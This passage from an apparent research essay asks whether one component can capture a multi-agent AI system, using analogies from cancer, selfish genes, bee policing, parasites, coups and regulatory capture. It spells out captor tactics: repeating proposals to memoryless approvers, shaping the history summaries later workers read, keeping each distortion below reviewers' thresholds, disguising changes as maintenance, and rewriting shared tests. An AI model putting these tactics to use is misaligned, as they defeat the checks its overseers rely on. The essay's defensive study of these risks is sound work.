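| Interpret history | Whoever explains past events shapes later decisions | Write the summary that new workers read |

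Repeating a proposal makes it more likely to pass eventually. If it has a 5% chance each time and the attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Repetition helps only if the decision is hard to reverse. A human committee may also lose patience with a member who keeps raising the same subject, whereas an approver with no memory sees each Larch proposal as if it were the first. Interpreting history should also work better on such agents, because they have no memories to check against the scheduler's summary. A record that the scheduler cannot edit would remove much of this advantage.

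Cohen and March based their advice on watching organizations and did not compare members who followed it with members who didn't. The tactics also depend on most other members not using them. A professor who dislikes what a persistent colleague is doing can start going to every meeting too, but the sixty proposers can't do the same because each one stops when its task ends.

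## Whether parts can suppress a defector without central direction

No cell in the human body oversees the rest, and most cells die long before the body does, much like the sixty proposers. Most bodies still suppress rogue cells for decades. Cancer develops when this suppression fails, and biologists know far more about these failures and defences than anyone knows about composites of AI agents.

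The incoherence here is mainly a division of interests, because a lineage of cells can gain from growth that harms the rest of the body. The division starts with noise, in the form of copying errors in DNA. These errors have no common direction, but natural selection multiplies the ones that help a cell leave more descendants.

### How a tumour grows without a plan

A dividing cell occasionally miscopies a gene. Most errors do nothing or harm the cell, but a few damage a gene that limits growth. The cell then divides slightly more often than its neighbours, though it has no goal, and its descendants inherit the damage. As the lineage grows, it contains more cells in which a second error can occur. Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cancer*, considers ten million cells that divide once a day, with a one-in-a-billion chance per division of an error that speeds up growth by 10%. In this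 model, a mutant lineage has a 28% chance of arising and taking over the whole population within a year.

This kind of selection requires copying. The 100 agents in the accounting program don't reproduce, but the company might copy the notes of whichever scheduler got the most changes approved. The company would then be selecting for schedulers that win votes, even if no scheduler was trying to gain influence.

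Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, describe cancer as cheating, by which they mean breaking a shared rule in a way that gives the cheater an advantage. They stress that it is not an evolved strategy. They list five rules that cells in a body normally follow, and cancers break all of them:

| Rule | How cancer cells break it | A counterpart in the accounting program |
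|---|---|---|
| Limit cell division | They keep dividing | An agent starts extra copies of itself |
| Die when damaged or no longer needed | They survive | An agent keeps running after its task |
| Do a specialized job | They never mature into a working cell type | A reviewer stops reviewing and writes code |
| Share resources | They draw in blood vessels and take more than their share | An agent uses up the computing budget |
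| Maintain the surroundings | They break down the material that supports tissue | An agent rewrites shared tests so that its own work passes |

Biologists have seen the third kind of cheating, in which cells don't do their specialized jobs, in every form of multicellular life. An agent that stops doing its assigned job might likewise be an early sign of trouble, although a confused agent would do the same.

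### Suicide, patrols and neighbours

The most local defence is inside the cell itself. The gene *TP53* codes for a protein, p53, that can respond to damaged DNA by stopping the cell from dividing or making it kill itself, without needing a signal from elsewhere. But this defence is part of the cell it has to stop, so it can be damaged too, and most human cancers carry a mutated *TP53*. An instruction telling the scheduler to shut down if it starts favouring Larch would have the same weakness, since whatever changed the scheduler's goal might also change how it treats the instruction.

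Immune cells provide an outside check. Some inspect protein fragments that other cells display on their surfaces, and kill cells whose fragments look foreign. Tumours can escape by displaying fewer fragments. Aktipis and colleagues note that tumours also often benefit from the immune response, because inflammation helps them grow. Tumours do this without superior intelligence, but the result fits Christiano's warning that an immune system can end up helping what it should suppress.

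Ordinary neighbouring cells can also remove a cell. *Tumour–host interactions in Drosophila* (2026) describes fruit flies with mutations known as Minute. Flies with such a mutation in every cell develop slowly but form normal organs. When a patch of these mutant cells grows among healthy ones, it dies off, starting at the border. Biologists call this process cell competition, and it also removes some cancerous mutants.

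However, cell competition favours the fitter cell, which is not always the healthy one. *Tumor initiation and early tumorigenesis* (2024) describes "supercompetitor" mutants that eliminate the normal cells around them and spread into the space left behind. A composite that replaced its lowest-scoring agents every week would run the same risk. It would remove a scheduler that promoted Larch clumsily, but if Larch changes scored well, it would remove the schedulers that opposed them.

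### Layouts that flush mutants out

In some tissues, the arrangement of cells limits cheaters. Nowak explains this with a model he calls the linear process. A thousand cells stand in a row, with a stem cell at the left end. Whenever a cell divides, its two daughters take its place, every cell to their right shifts over by one place, and the cell at the far right dies. The descendants of every cell but the stem cell are therefore eventually pushed to the right end and die, however fast they divide. A mutation in a random cell takes over the row with a probability of 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of cells, regardless of its growth advantage.

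In a well-mixed group of cells, by contrast, a mutant that grows *r* times as fast as the others takes over with probability

(1 − 1/*r*)/(1 − 1/*r*ᴺ)

which is about 9% for a 10% advantage and 1,000 cells. Nowak compares the two layouts in an organ with ten million such groups. After 70 years, mutants have taken over about 23,000 of the well-mixed groups but only 26 of the rows. Part of the difference comes from his assumption that the stem cell divides every ten days while cells in the mixed groups divide daily. If the stem cell also divided daily, mutants would take over about 256 rows, so the layout alone reduces the number by a factor of about 90.

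The lining of the human colon consists of tiny pits called crypts, and *Fixation and Spread of Somatic Mutations in Adult Human Colonic Epithelium* (2018) estimates that each has about seven active stem cells. The descendants of a mutated stem cell take several years to displace the others and fill the crypt. Crypts also rarely split in two, so a mutant that fills one usually stays there. Mutations that promote cancer speed up both the filling and the splitting, so this layout slows their spread but doesn't stop it.

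*Animal Cell Differentiation Patterns Suppress Somatic Evolution* (2007) proposes that animals suppress cheaters by having long-lived stem cells divide rarely and leaving most of the division to cells that do not last. A bounded worker resembles one of these short-lived cells, because whatever goes wrong in it disappears when its task ends. The equivalent of the stem cell is whatever the next worker starts from, such as the model's weights, the standing instructions or the shared code. The scheduler in the accounting program combines long life with wide influence, since it keeps its notes for months and affects thousands of decisions. Giving the notes to one component and the scheduling to a series of short-lived ones would separate the two.

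But suppressing selection has a drawback. Hindersin, Werner and colleagues (2016) point out in *Should tissue structure suppress or amplify selection to minimize cancer risk?* that in small populations, a layout that holds back fast-growing mutants usually also lets harmful mutations build up, because healthier cells cannot outcompete the cells that carry them. In a composite, always restarting from the same instructions would preserve any mistakes in those instructions, even if some workers had found a better way.

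### Elephants and Peto's paradox

Larger systems have more parts that can go wrong. In 1977 the epidemiologist Richard Peto observed that humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long. If every cell had the same risk of becoming cancerous each year, humans would get about 30,000 times as much cancer as mice. They get far less than that, a discrepancy now known as Peto's paradox.

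*Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants* (Abegglen, Caulin and colleagues, 2015) estimates from records of 644 elephant deaths that cancer kills 4.81% of elephants, compared with 11% to 25% of humans. Humans inherit one copy of *TP53* from each parent, while African elephants inherit at least 20 from each. In the study, radiation caused 14.64% of elephant white blood cells to self-destruct, compared with 7.17% of those from healthy humans and 2.71% of those from people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome. People with the syndrome have only one working *TP53* gene in each cell and a lifetime cancer risk above 90%. All the elephant cells in this comparison came from a single animal.

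*P53 at the start of the 21st century* (2017) suggests that proteins from the extra copies protect ordinary p53 from being broken down. The cell would then have a reserve of p53 that can act quickly after damage, so the extra copies would make a single defense more responsive rather than act as 20 independent defenses.

Other species have different defences. Bowhead whales are unusually good at repairing DNA, according to Paniagua and Joyce (2026) in *Insights into a long life without cancer*. *From mice to humans* (2026) describes a comparison of 16 mammals in which long-lived species accumulated far fewer mutations per year, so the species had similar totals by the end of life. These defences reduce the number of defectors that arise, whereas the elephant's removes them after they appear.

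Researchers now dispute whether elephants are exceptionally resistant to cancer. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, analysed 263 species and found that larger ones get more cancer. Asian elephants had less than their size would predict, about as much as an animal a tenth as heavy, but their rate was not exceptionally low. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that the paradox is that size has a far smaller effect than the number of cells implies, not that it has no effect. They also cite estimates of malignant tumours in Asian elephants ranging from 0.4% to 14.6%, so any single figure deserves little weight. Both sides accept that large animals have evolved better defences, which is what matters for composites.

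A small improvement in defences can offset a large increase in size. In the model Abegglen and colleagues used, an animal with 100 times as many cells as a human needs a mutation rate only 2.17 times lower to have the same cancer risk. A cell in such models becomes cancerous only after several mutations, and a lower mutation rate makes each one less likely. With six mutations, the combined reduction is 2.17⁶, or about 100. If a captor likewise had to get past six independent checks, a composite could grow a hundredfold without added risk as long as each check failed a little less than half as often as before. Checks that all run on the same model would not be independent, so the benefit would be much smaller.

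### The parliament of genes

Conflicts also arise between genes in the same body. A selfish genetic element is a stretch of DNA that increases its own chance of being passed on at the expense of other genes, like the Y chromosome variant that makes all of a mouse's offspring male. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh argued that a "parliament of genes" would suppress such elements. The other genes are passed on less when the body has fewer offspring, and they far outnumber the element, so a mutation that disables it is likely to appear among them and spread.

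Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, turned this into a model. A gene changes some trait of the body, which raises its own chance of reaching each offspring from 1/2 to (1 + *t*)/2 but reduces the number of offspring by a fraction *c*. It spreads if

*c* < *t*(1 − *c*)

With *t* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.2, the gene reaches 75% of its carriers' offspring and spreads easily, even though carriers have 20% fewer offspring. A suppressor elsewhere in the genome then spreads if disabling the gene reduces the body's offspring by less than the gene does. This reduction is usually small. If it is 1%, the body is 19 percentage points better off than with the gene active, and the selfish gene loses its advantage.

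A weak selfish gene can survive because suppressing it would reduce fitness more than the gene does. But selection favours versions that distort the trait more strongly, up to the point where the lost offspring outweigh the gain in transmission. Before reaching that point, they usually become harmful enough for a suppressor to spread. A scheduler that can plan can avoid this by keeping each distortion small. If checking a change takes ten minutes and each Larch change wastes only five, a reviewer that compares these times one change at a time will let them all through, and 1,000 of them will waste about 83 hours.

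Scott and West also let new selfish genes and new suppressors keep appearing. They call the genes that would gain from a distortion the "cabal" and the rest the "commonwealth". If the cabal makes up a share *θ* of the genome and each of its genes has the full effect *k* until a suppressor stops it, the average distortion over time is about

*k* × *θ*/(1 − *θ*) × (*ρ*ᴅ/*ρ*ₛ)

where *ρ*ᴅ and *ρ*ₛ are the rates at which each gene produces new distortions and new suppressors. For the genes that would gain from a surplus of daughters in humans, *θ* is about 0.04. At equal rates, the average distortion is then about 4% of the full effect. The size of the genome drops out of the formula.

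A third answer to whether a larger composite is easier to capture is that it depends on the captor's share, not the number of parts. One scheduler among 100 equally inventive agents would achieve about 1% of its full effect, but a scheduler that found new tactics 50 times as fast as each of the others found countermeasures would achieve about half of it. The accounting agents would do worse than the genes if their instructions gave them no way to develop countermeasures.

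Evidence of suppression in nature comes from Segregation Distorter, a set of fruit-fly genes that kills sperm carrying the rival chromosome. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 90 strains in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* and concluded that widespread suppressors keep it from spreading. Segregation Distorter does not gain by distorting a trait, so it falls outside Scott and West's model, but it shows that other genes can contain a selfish one. They don't always succeed. *Ancient gene drives* (2019) discusses selfish elements that have persisted at stable levels, perhaps for hundreds of thousands of years.

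### Bees that eat each other's eggs

Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. In *Worker policing in the honeybee*, Ratnieks and Visscher (1989) showed that workers discriminate strongly against eggs laid by other workers. Workers eat these eggs, and only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son.

The explanation is how closely the bees are related. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own sons and 0.25 to the queen's. Her relatedness to another worker's sons is 0.375 if the queen mated with one male, but only 0.15 if she mated with ten, which is typical of honeybees. A honeybee worker therefore does best if her own sons survive and next best if the queen's do. Natural selection favours workers that eat other workers' eggs, so the workers stop one another from reproducing.

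Reviewers with suitable preferences could police a composite in the same way. Suppose each of the 25 reviewers has a different favourite database but prefers the current one to any of the others' favourites. Because their favourites differ, every proposed switch loses by 24 votes to one, even though no reviewer is trying to protect the system. The current database beats every alternative, so an agenda setter cannot use a voting cycle to get a different result.

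In *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (2008), Ratnieks and Wenseleers compare insect colonies with and without policing, the destruction of eggs laid by workers. In honeybee colonies that have lost their queen, policing stops and about 40% of workers lay eggs. In colonies with a queen, only 0.01% to 0.1% do. Losing a queen changes more than policing, but a comparison of ten species also found that fewer workers lay eggs in species that destroy workers' eggs more reliably.

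This kind of deterrence works because a worker bee that lays eggs is not doing other work, so laying isn't worthwhile if almost every egg dies. Honeybees destroy about 98% of workers' eggs. A scheduler may lose nothing by failing, so reviewers that caught 98% of Larch changes might not deter it from trying again.

Policing also does harm when it hits the wrong target. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* found that workers mistakenly removed 9.6% of the queen's eggs from cells for males and 4.1% from cells for workers. The queen replaced most of them within three days, so the lasting loss was under 2% for both types of cell. Mistaken rejections would do similarly little harm in the accounting program if proposers could easily resubmit good changes. The body tolerates mistakes less well. *The p53 Super-Hub Architecture* (2026) describes mice with constantly active p53 that resisted cancer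 but aged much faster.

Some bees evade policing. Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that other workers leave alone, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. Some Asian honeybees lay in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen, where the resident bees don't destroy the eggs. A scheduler could similarly disguise a Larch change as routine maintenance, or send it to a part of the program that no reviewer covers.

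### What carries over to composites

Cancer is a poor model of capture because a tumour does not steer the body. It redirects blood and nutrients to itself, but the body behaves much as before until it weakens. Lynch (2025) writes in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* that this exploitation eventually threatens the survival of the whole organism, and the tumour normally dies with it. Cancer is therefore closer to disruption, and parasites that direct their host's behaviour are a better model of capture.

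Selfish genes that distort a trait resemble a goal-directed component more closely than tumours do. A selfish X chromosome can push the sex ratio towards daughters, and a selfish Y towards sons, so replacing one with the other reverses the bias, as in the goal swap. Scott and West's conclusion that the majority of genes usually wins is therefore better evidence about capture than the rarity of cancer is, although selfish genes have no foresight.

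The body's cells also have a common interest that AI components may lack. They carry almost the same genome, and most can pass it on only if the body reproduces. A composite assembled from different companies' agents has no equivalent. Copies of one model share their weights, but this does not give them a common stake in the accounting program, and they can also share a fault. A leaning towards Larch in the weights would resemble Li-Fraumeni syndrome, where every cell has the same weakened defence, more than a tumour, which starts in one cell among healthy neighbours.

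Policing among bees suggests that a common genome may not be essential. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) reports that workers police one another to make the colony more efficient, and not purely because of kinship. Ratnieks and Wenseleers also describe policing in some species whose queens mate only once, where relatedness alone would not favour it. Across more than 100 species, however, policing was more common where relatedness did favour it. Agents with a common stake in the result might therefore police one another even if they are not copies. Developers would have to create that stake through training or rewards, whereas natural selection gave it to the bees.

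### An experiment on peer policing

Evidence that local policing works in AI composites would have to come from systems without a supervisor. Shen and colleagues' supervising agent improved results, but it watched over the whole group, so that result supports central oversight. A suitable experiment would repeat the goal swap, allowing the other agents to reject one another's work in some runs but not in others. None of them would know which agent had the goal. If policing works, the choice of goal should greatly affect the program without these checks and barely affect it with them, even after the scheduler has had many rounds to learn from its rejections. The experimenters would also have to count the good changes the agents rejected, since a group that blocked everything would pass the test.

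A second experiment could look for something like Peto's paradox. Researchers would give every agent the same small chance of receiving a persistent goal and compare systems of 100 and 1,000 agents. If captures were rare and there were no defence, the larger systems should be captured up to about ten times as often. A much smaller increase would suggest that something limits defectors as the system grows. Switching off the checks would show whether the cause was policing or the greater number of votes a captor needs. The researchers should also repeat both experiments with reviewers that run on a different model from the scheduler's. If policing works only with a different model, it depends on differences between the parts, and a system made of copies of one model would lack that protection.

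## Whether a captor needs a control centre to seize

A system without a centre may have a simpler defence than policing by neighbours, which is that it has nothing worth seizing. If a single lead agent assigned all the work in the accounting program, a captor would only need to control that agent, because the other 99 already follow its orders. Without a lead agent, the captor would have to win over the agents one at a time. On this argument, coherence makes capture easier because whoever controls the mechanism that coordinates the agents can direct them all.

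Incoherence here means division, especially of authority among parts that have their own aims. This is different from lacking a centre. A flock of starlings turns together without a leader, and a company with one all-powerful director can still make erratic decisions. The argument therefore contains two claims, that a captor needs parts that work together and that it needs a centre from which to direct them. The example of parasites suggests that the first claim is better supported than the second.

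### A fungus that stays out of the brain

*Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* is a group of closely related fungi that infect carpenter ants. The fungus grows inside an ant for a couple of weeks. The ant then leaves its nest, climbs a plant, bites into the underside of a leaf or twig and dies there. A stalk grows out of its head and drops spores onto the ants below. The entomologist David Hughes told Chris Palmer in *What Zombie Ants Are Teaching Us About Fungal Infections* (2018) that ants clear dead bodies out of their nests, so a fungus that killed its host there would lose the body before it could release spores.

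In 2017 Maridel Fredericksen, Hughes and their colleagues examined ants at the moment of the bite. Penn State's *'Zombie ant' brains left intact by fungal parasite* describes how they cut tissue into slices 50 nanometres thick, photographed them and rebuilt the tissue in three dimensions. They infected other ants with *Beauveria bassiana*, a fungus that attacks many kinds of insect, to tell the effects of manipulation from those of ordinary infection. *Ophiocordyceps* cells had spread through the head, thorax, abdomen and legs. They surrounded and entered the muscle fibres, and many had joined into networks. The team found many cells just outside the brain but none inside it.

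Hughes compares the fungus to a puppeteer that pulls the ant's muscles directly. If he is right, a captor can bypass the control centre. But the images show only where the fungal cells are. Hughes told Palmer he suspected the cells release chemicals that make the muscles contract, but nobody had yet demonstrated this. He also couldn't explain the final bite and thought the brain was involved, partly because early images suggested that infected ants have more receptors for serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells.

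An earlier experiment, which Hughes also worked on, supports a role for the brain. De Bekker, Quevillon and colleagues (2014), in *Species-specific ant brain manipulation by a specialized fungal parasite*, kept the fungus next to brains taken from different ant species and found that it released different chemicals depending on the species. So the fungus may steer the brain from outside. An agent could similarly steer a lead agent by writing most of what the lead agent reads, without changing its instructions.

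The lancet liver fluke, another parasite of ants, does enter the brain, where Martín-Vega, Garbout and colleagues (2018) imaged it in *3D virtual histology at the host/parasite interface*. An infected ant may carry dozens of fluke larvae in its abdomen, but usually only one settles in the brain. The ant then clamps itself to a blade of grass, where a grazing sheep may eat it and the larvae in its abdomen. The fungus, by contrast, fills so much of the body that Hughes called the infected ants "a fungus in ants' clothing". Seizing the control centre seems to save a captor a great deal of work, but a captor can succeed without it.

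Both parasites still need a body whose parts work together. The ant could already walk and bite before the fungus infected it, and *Multiomic interpretation of fungus-infected ant metabolomes during manipulated summit disease* (2023) suggests that manipulation may draw on behaviours that are easy to co-opt. A group of agents that all act on one shared task file has no control centre either, but whoever writes to the file can direct the group.

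### A worker that passes for a queen

A honeybee queen's scent keeps workers' ovaries from developing and stops the workers from raising new queens. She gives no orders, but she is a limited kind of control centre because the whole colony responds to a signal from her alone. Cape honeybee workers, from the southern tip of Africa, can make the same signal. They can also produce daughters without mating, so one worker can found a line of near-identical females.

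In 1990 beekeepers moved about 400 Cape honeybee colonies north into the range of another subspecies, the African lowland honeybee. Two years later, beekeepers had lost an estimated 50,000 or more lowland colonies, according to *Usurpation of African Apis mellifera scutellata colonies by parasitic Apis mellifera capensis* (Martin, Wossler and Kryger, 2002). The Cape bees that parasitised these colonies all descend from one worker. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* (Neumann and Pirk, 2019) reports that her descendants had spread over about 275,000 square kilometres. The geneticist Benjamin Oldroyd told Live Science for *Single bee is making an immortal clone army* that they cause 10% of lowland colonies to collapse every year.

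*Behavioural basis for social parasitism of Cape honeybees (Apis mellifera capensis)* (Neumann and Hepburn, 2002) describes how a Cape worker takes over a host colony. She gets past the guards, keeps away from the queen and induces host workers to feed her. Her ovaries develop and she begins to smell like a queen, so other workers may back away from her instead of attacking. Her eggs escape the policing that destroys most workers' eggs, and the host's nurses feed her larvae more than they feed the host colony's. Eventually the host queen disappears.

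Cape honey bee workers need no special skill to enter another colony. Beekman, Wossler and Martin found in *Parasitic Cape honey bee workers* (2002) that guards admitted 15% of Cape workers and 18% of lowland workers from other colonies. Cape workers differ from lowland workers in what they do once inside.

Martin, Wossler and Kryger surveyed 120 infested colonies, of which 55 were already dead and empty. In nine of the ten colonies where they studied foraging, parasites made up about 22% of the adults but only 2.7% of the foragers. As the host workers die, the food runs out. In a simulation with intermediate assumptions about egg-laying, a single invader had about 4,000 descendants in the colony after 58 days. Across a wide range of starting conditions, the colony died within 8 to 15 weeks.

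The colonies also failed to replace their queens. Forty-eight of the 120 colonies had recently built cells for raising new queens, and 64 of these cells looked as though a queen had already emerged, but the researchers found no adult queen in any colony. Neumann and Hepburn attribute this failure partly to the parasites' scent, which suppresses the rearing of a replacement. A captor that imitates the control centre can therefore prevent the system from replacing the real one.

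Nobody knows how the host queen is lost, though the parasites may kill her or outcompete her chemically. Researchers also disagree about how well she can defend herself. Martin, Beekman and Wossler (2002), in *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing*, reported that parasites develop their ovaries even when the host has a queen. Mumoki, Pirk and colleagues (2018), in *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens*, found active ovaries in three of 28 parasites from colonies with a queen and in all 36 from colonies without one. They suggest that parasites from queenless colonies arrive further along in their development and are harder to suppress. If a living queen usually suppresses parasites, they may be better at replacing a lost queen than at displacing a living one. A composite with a lead agent might then be most at risk while somebody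 is replacing or restarting that agent.

The parasites' apparent capture of the colony lasts only several weeks. During that time the colony's work goes into raising their offspring, but the parasites use up the workers that feed them. The lineage survives by moving to other hives, often with human help. Neumann and Hepburn point out that the border zone between the two subspecies seemed stable until beekeepers carried colonies across it. Commercial beekeepers who move their hives have more infestations than hobbyists who don't, and opening a hive and smoking the bees lets parasites past the guards. An operator who copied agents and their notes from one project to the next could spread a captor in the same way.

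Host colonies can improve their defences. Neumann and Pirk put 50 young parasites into each of four lowland colonies, removed the survivors after ten days, and put in 50 more a day and a half later. The parasites' average daily mortality rose from 19.7% to 39.4%. A parasite needs about 6.5 days before it can lay eggs. At those rates, about 12 of the first 50 would live long enough to lay, but only two of the second 50. Even two may be too many, since the whole lineage began with one parasite. The colonies also removed ordinary lowland bees faster the second time, so part of the improvement was a greater tendency to reject any newcomer.

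### Different weaknesses

Honeybee queens mate with a dozen or more males, though one would supply all the sperm they need. *Queen bee promiscuity boosts hive health* (2006) describes how Thomas Seeley and David Tarpy tested whether having many fathers protects a colony from disease. Tarpy inseminated some queens with sperm from ten drones and others with sperm from one. Seeley then sprayed the brood of 24 ten-father colonies and 25 one-father colonies with spores of American foulbrood, a bacterial disease that kills larvae. Several months later, the disease had affected the ten-father colonies significantly less. Even more fathers may help further. *Honey Bee Colonies Headed by Hyperpolyandrous Queens Have Improved Brood Rearing Efficiency* (Delaplane, Pietravalle and colleagues, 2015) reports parasitic mites in a smaller share of samples from colonies with 30 or 60 fathers than from colonies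 with 15.

The average benefit across studies is small. Soper, Ekroth and Martins (2021), in *Direct evidence for increased disease resistance in polyandrous broods*, combined eight studies, mostly of bees, and estimated an advantage of 0.23 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen diverse brood would be healthier than a randomly chosen uniform one about 56% of the time. The true figure may be lower, because studies that find no benefit seem less likely to be published. One honeybee study found no effect, but it compared queens with 10 to 28 mates, so even its least diverse colonies had many fathers.

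A colony can be genetically diverse and still coherent. A colony whose workers have ten different fathers between them still has one queen and one nest, and the workers cooperate as before. But they differ in which infections they can resist, so a germ that easily infects one father's daughters may fail with another's. Twenty-five reviewers running on several different models could likewise have exactly the same goal without all being vulnerable to the same trick. Foulbrood kills larvae without steering the colony, so this is evidence about disruption, but a captor that relied on one shared weakness would face the same obstacle.

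Uniformity can be a weakness in a captor too. Neumann and Pirk suggest that host colonies may find the Cape lineage easier to recognize on a second encounter because its members are so alike. If a captor consisted of many copies of one scheduler, reviewers who had identified one copy would likewise find the others easier to recognize.

### Seizing a state

In *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968), the strategist Edward Luttwak describes a coup as the takeover of a small but critical part of the state, which the plotters then use to remove the government's control over the rest. Luttwak sets three conditions for a coup: only a small part of the population takes part in politics, foreign powers have limited influence over the country's internal affairs, and the state has a political centre. If there are several centres, the plotters must be able to identify them. They don't need to persuade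 most officials, because officials are used to obeying whoever is at the top.

The Kapp Putsch failed even though its plotters seized the centre of government. In March 1920, troops occupied Berlin, the German government fled, and Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. But senior civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut the city down. He gave up within five days. Control of the centre was useless once the people it depended on stopped obeying. Kapp would have met much less resistance from agents that carry out any instruction arriving through the usual channel.

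A second centre can also defeat a coup. The plotters of the August 1991 Soviet coup included the head of the KGB and the ministers of defence and the interior, and had confined President Gorbachev to his holiday home. But Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, had his own government in Moscow. Opponents gathered around it, and the coup collapsed in three days.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mainly want to avoid fighting one another, so they join the side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to seize a radio station and announce that they have already succeeded. A broadcast channel can make a scattered army move together even though it isn't a command centre and nobody has to obey it. A message board that every agent reads might have the same effect on a loosely coordinated AI system.

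### Madison's divided republic

James Madison thought a country could protect itself by having many rival interests. In *Federalist* No. 10 (1787), one of a series of essays defending the proposed American constitution, he defined a faction as a group united by a passion or interest that goes against the rights of others or the good of the whole. If the faction is a minority, the majority can outvote it. Such a faction "may clog the administration, it may convulse the society", but it cannot rule through the constitution. This is close to the difference between disrupting a system and capturing it.

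Madison worried more about a majority with a harmful aim. His remedy was a larger republic with more varied interests, where such a majority would be less likely to exist and would find it harder to act together. He thought people with a dishonest purpose trust one another less the more people need to agree. Drexler makes much the same argument about collusion among AI systems. Neither argument covers a faction that already has a majority on a small committee.

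In *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), Madison argues that writing down the limits of each branch of government is not enough. Each branch needs both the means to resist the others and a personal motive to do so, and therefore "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Officials have that motive when their own interests depend on the powers of their office.

Madison's design is hard to apply to a system of bounded components. A reviewer that stops when its task ends has no lasting interest in preserving reviewers' powers, so a scheduler could remove them one by one without much resistance. To copy the design, the company would have to give some reviewers such an interest, which would make them persistent components that might become captors themselves. Madison accepted that risk because he thought the ambitions would check one another, whereas Drexler's approach is to keep ambition out of most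 components.

### Splitting what regulators know

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort gave a different reason for dividing authority in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999). They model a company that knows more about its costs than the government does. The government relies on regulators to learn these costs, and the company can bribe them to keep quiet.

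A simplified example with invented numbers shows why separation can help. Suppose the company makes an extra 100 million if the government knows neither of two facts about the company's costs, but only an extra 20 million if the government knows one of them. A single regulator who knows both facts can sell silence for up to 100 million, so the government must offer at least that much to reward honesty. If two regulators know one fact each, and each expects the other to report honestly, either one's silence is worth only 20 million to the company. The government then needs to offer each regulator only 20 million. In Laffont and Martimort's model, a regulator may also be unsure what the other has found out, which makes a corrupt bargain harder to strike.

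Separating the regulators can instead cost the government more. If the company can earn the full 100 million by hiding either fact, each regulator's silence is worth 100 million, and the government has to pay 200 million in rewards instead of 100 million. Separation also fails if the regulators can negotiate with the company together. So splitting the checks on a Larch migration between a cost reviewer and a security reviewer helps only if an honest report from one of them is enough to stop a bad migration.

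### Why a small interest can beat a large one

Madison expected the majority to outvote a selfish minority. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why the majority often doesn't try. A tariff on sugar might earn five producers a million dollars each and cost a million households ten dollars each. The households lose twice as much as the producers gain, but any one producer would spend $100,000 on a campaign for the tariff, while no household would give up an evening to save ten dollars. The households all agree, but each would rather somebody else did the work, so the majority can fail to act even without division or noise.

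Agents can have the same problem. If a Larch change wastes one minute a day for each of the sixty proposers, and objecting takes the objector five minutes, no proposer saves time that day by objecting, although the group loses an hour. The parliament of genes avoids this problem because a gene that suppresses a selfish one benefits its own carriers and so spreads. A company could get a similar effect by giving one agent the job of objecting on everybody's behalf and rewarding it for changes it rightly stops, but that agent would then be an obvious target for a captor.

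The economist George Stigler applied this reasoning to government in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Stigler also compared American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farmers used more trucks, and lower where railways had more to lose from competing with trucks over short distances.

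Stigler's theory suggests that an agency with one narrow subject is especially vulnerable to capture, because the industry it regulates follows every decision and hardly anyone else does. Dividing a government into many such agencies would give each industry its own small agency to capture.

The same worry applies to local government. Madison argued that a small society contains fewer interests, so one of them can more easily dominate. Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee tested this argument with a model in their 2000 paper, *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*. In the model, two parties compete for votes, and a wealthy interest group pays for their campaigns. Some voters know the parties' policies, while others respond to campaign spending. Local government is easier to capture if local voters are less informed or the local rich are better organized, but the model also allows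 the opposite result. In later work on villages in West Bengal, Bardhan and Mookherjee found that local councils distributed credit and farming supplies to poor families fairly well. There was more bias against the poor in how higher levels of government divided money among villages.

### How common is regulatory capture?

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars diagnose capture too readily. They think a researcher should say what policy would have served the public, show that the actual policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Many well-known claims of capture show only the second of these. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation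 still does more good than harm.

A policy that benefits an industry is poor evidence of capture on its own. In a 2004 article, *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter modelled a drug regulator that responds to patients and learns about companies over time. Patients press hardest for the first drug against a disease, and the regulator knows most about companies it has dealt with before. Established companies can therefore get faster approval even if they have no influence over the regulator. The goal swap also separates benefit from capture, because the regulator in this model would keep favouring familiar companies whatever they wanted from it.

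The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling, became a standard example of capture after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Christopher Carrigan disputes that the agency was captured in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. The agency both regulated drilling and collected revenue from it, and for years politicians and much of the public had wanted more domestic oil. He argues that the agency was largely doing what politicians had asked. The government responded to the spill by dividing the agency's work among three new offices. If Carrigan is right, the split addressed conflicting instructions more than it addressed a captor.

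Scholars don't agree on how many agencies have been captured, and the two sides would count differently. Stigler's followers look at who benefits, while Carpenter and Moss also want proof of how the industry secured the benefit. The second standard seems better for deciding whether one party has control, although it will miss influence that leaves no record. Even a strong case of capture may not last. Congress voted to deregulate the airlines in 1978, although most of them objected, and their regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, closed at the end of 1984.

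### When dividing authority protects a system

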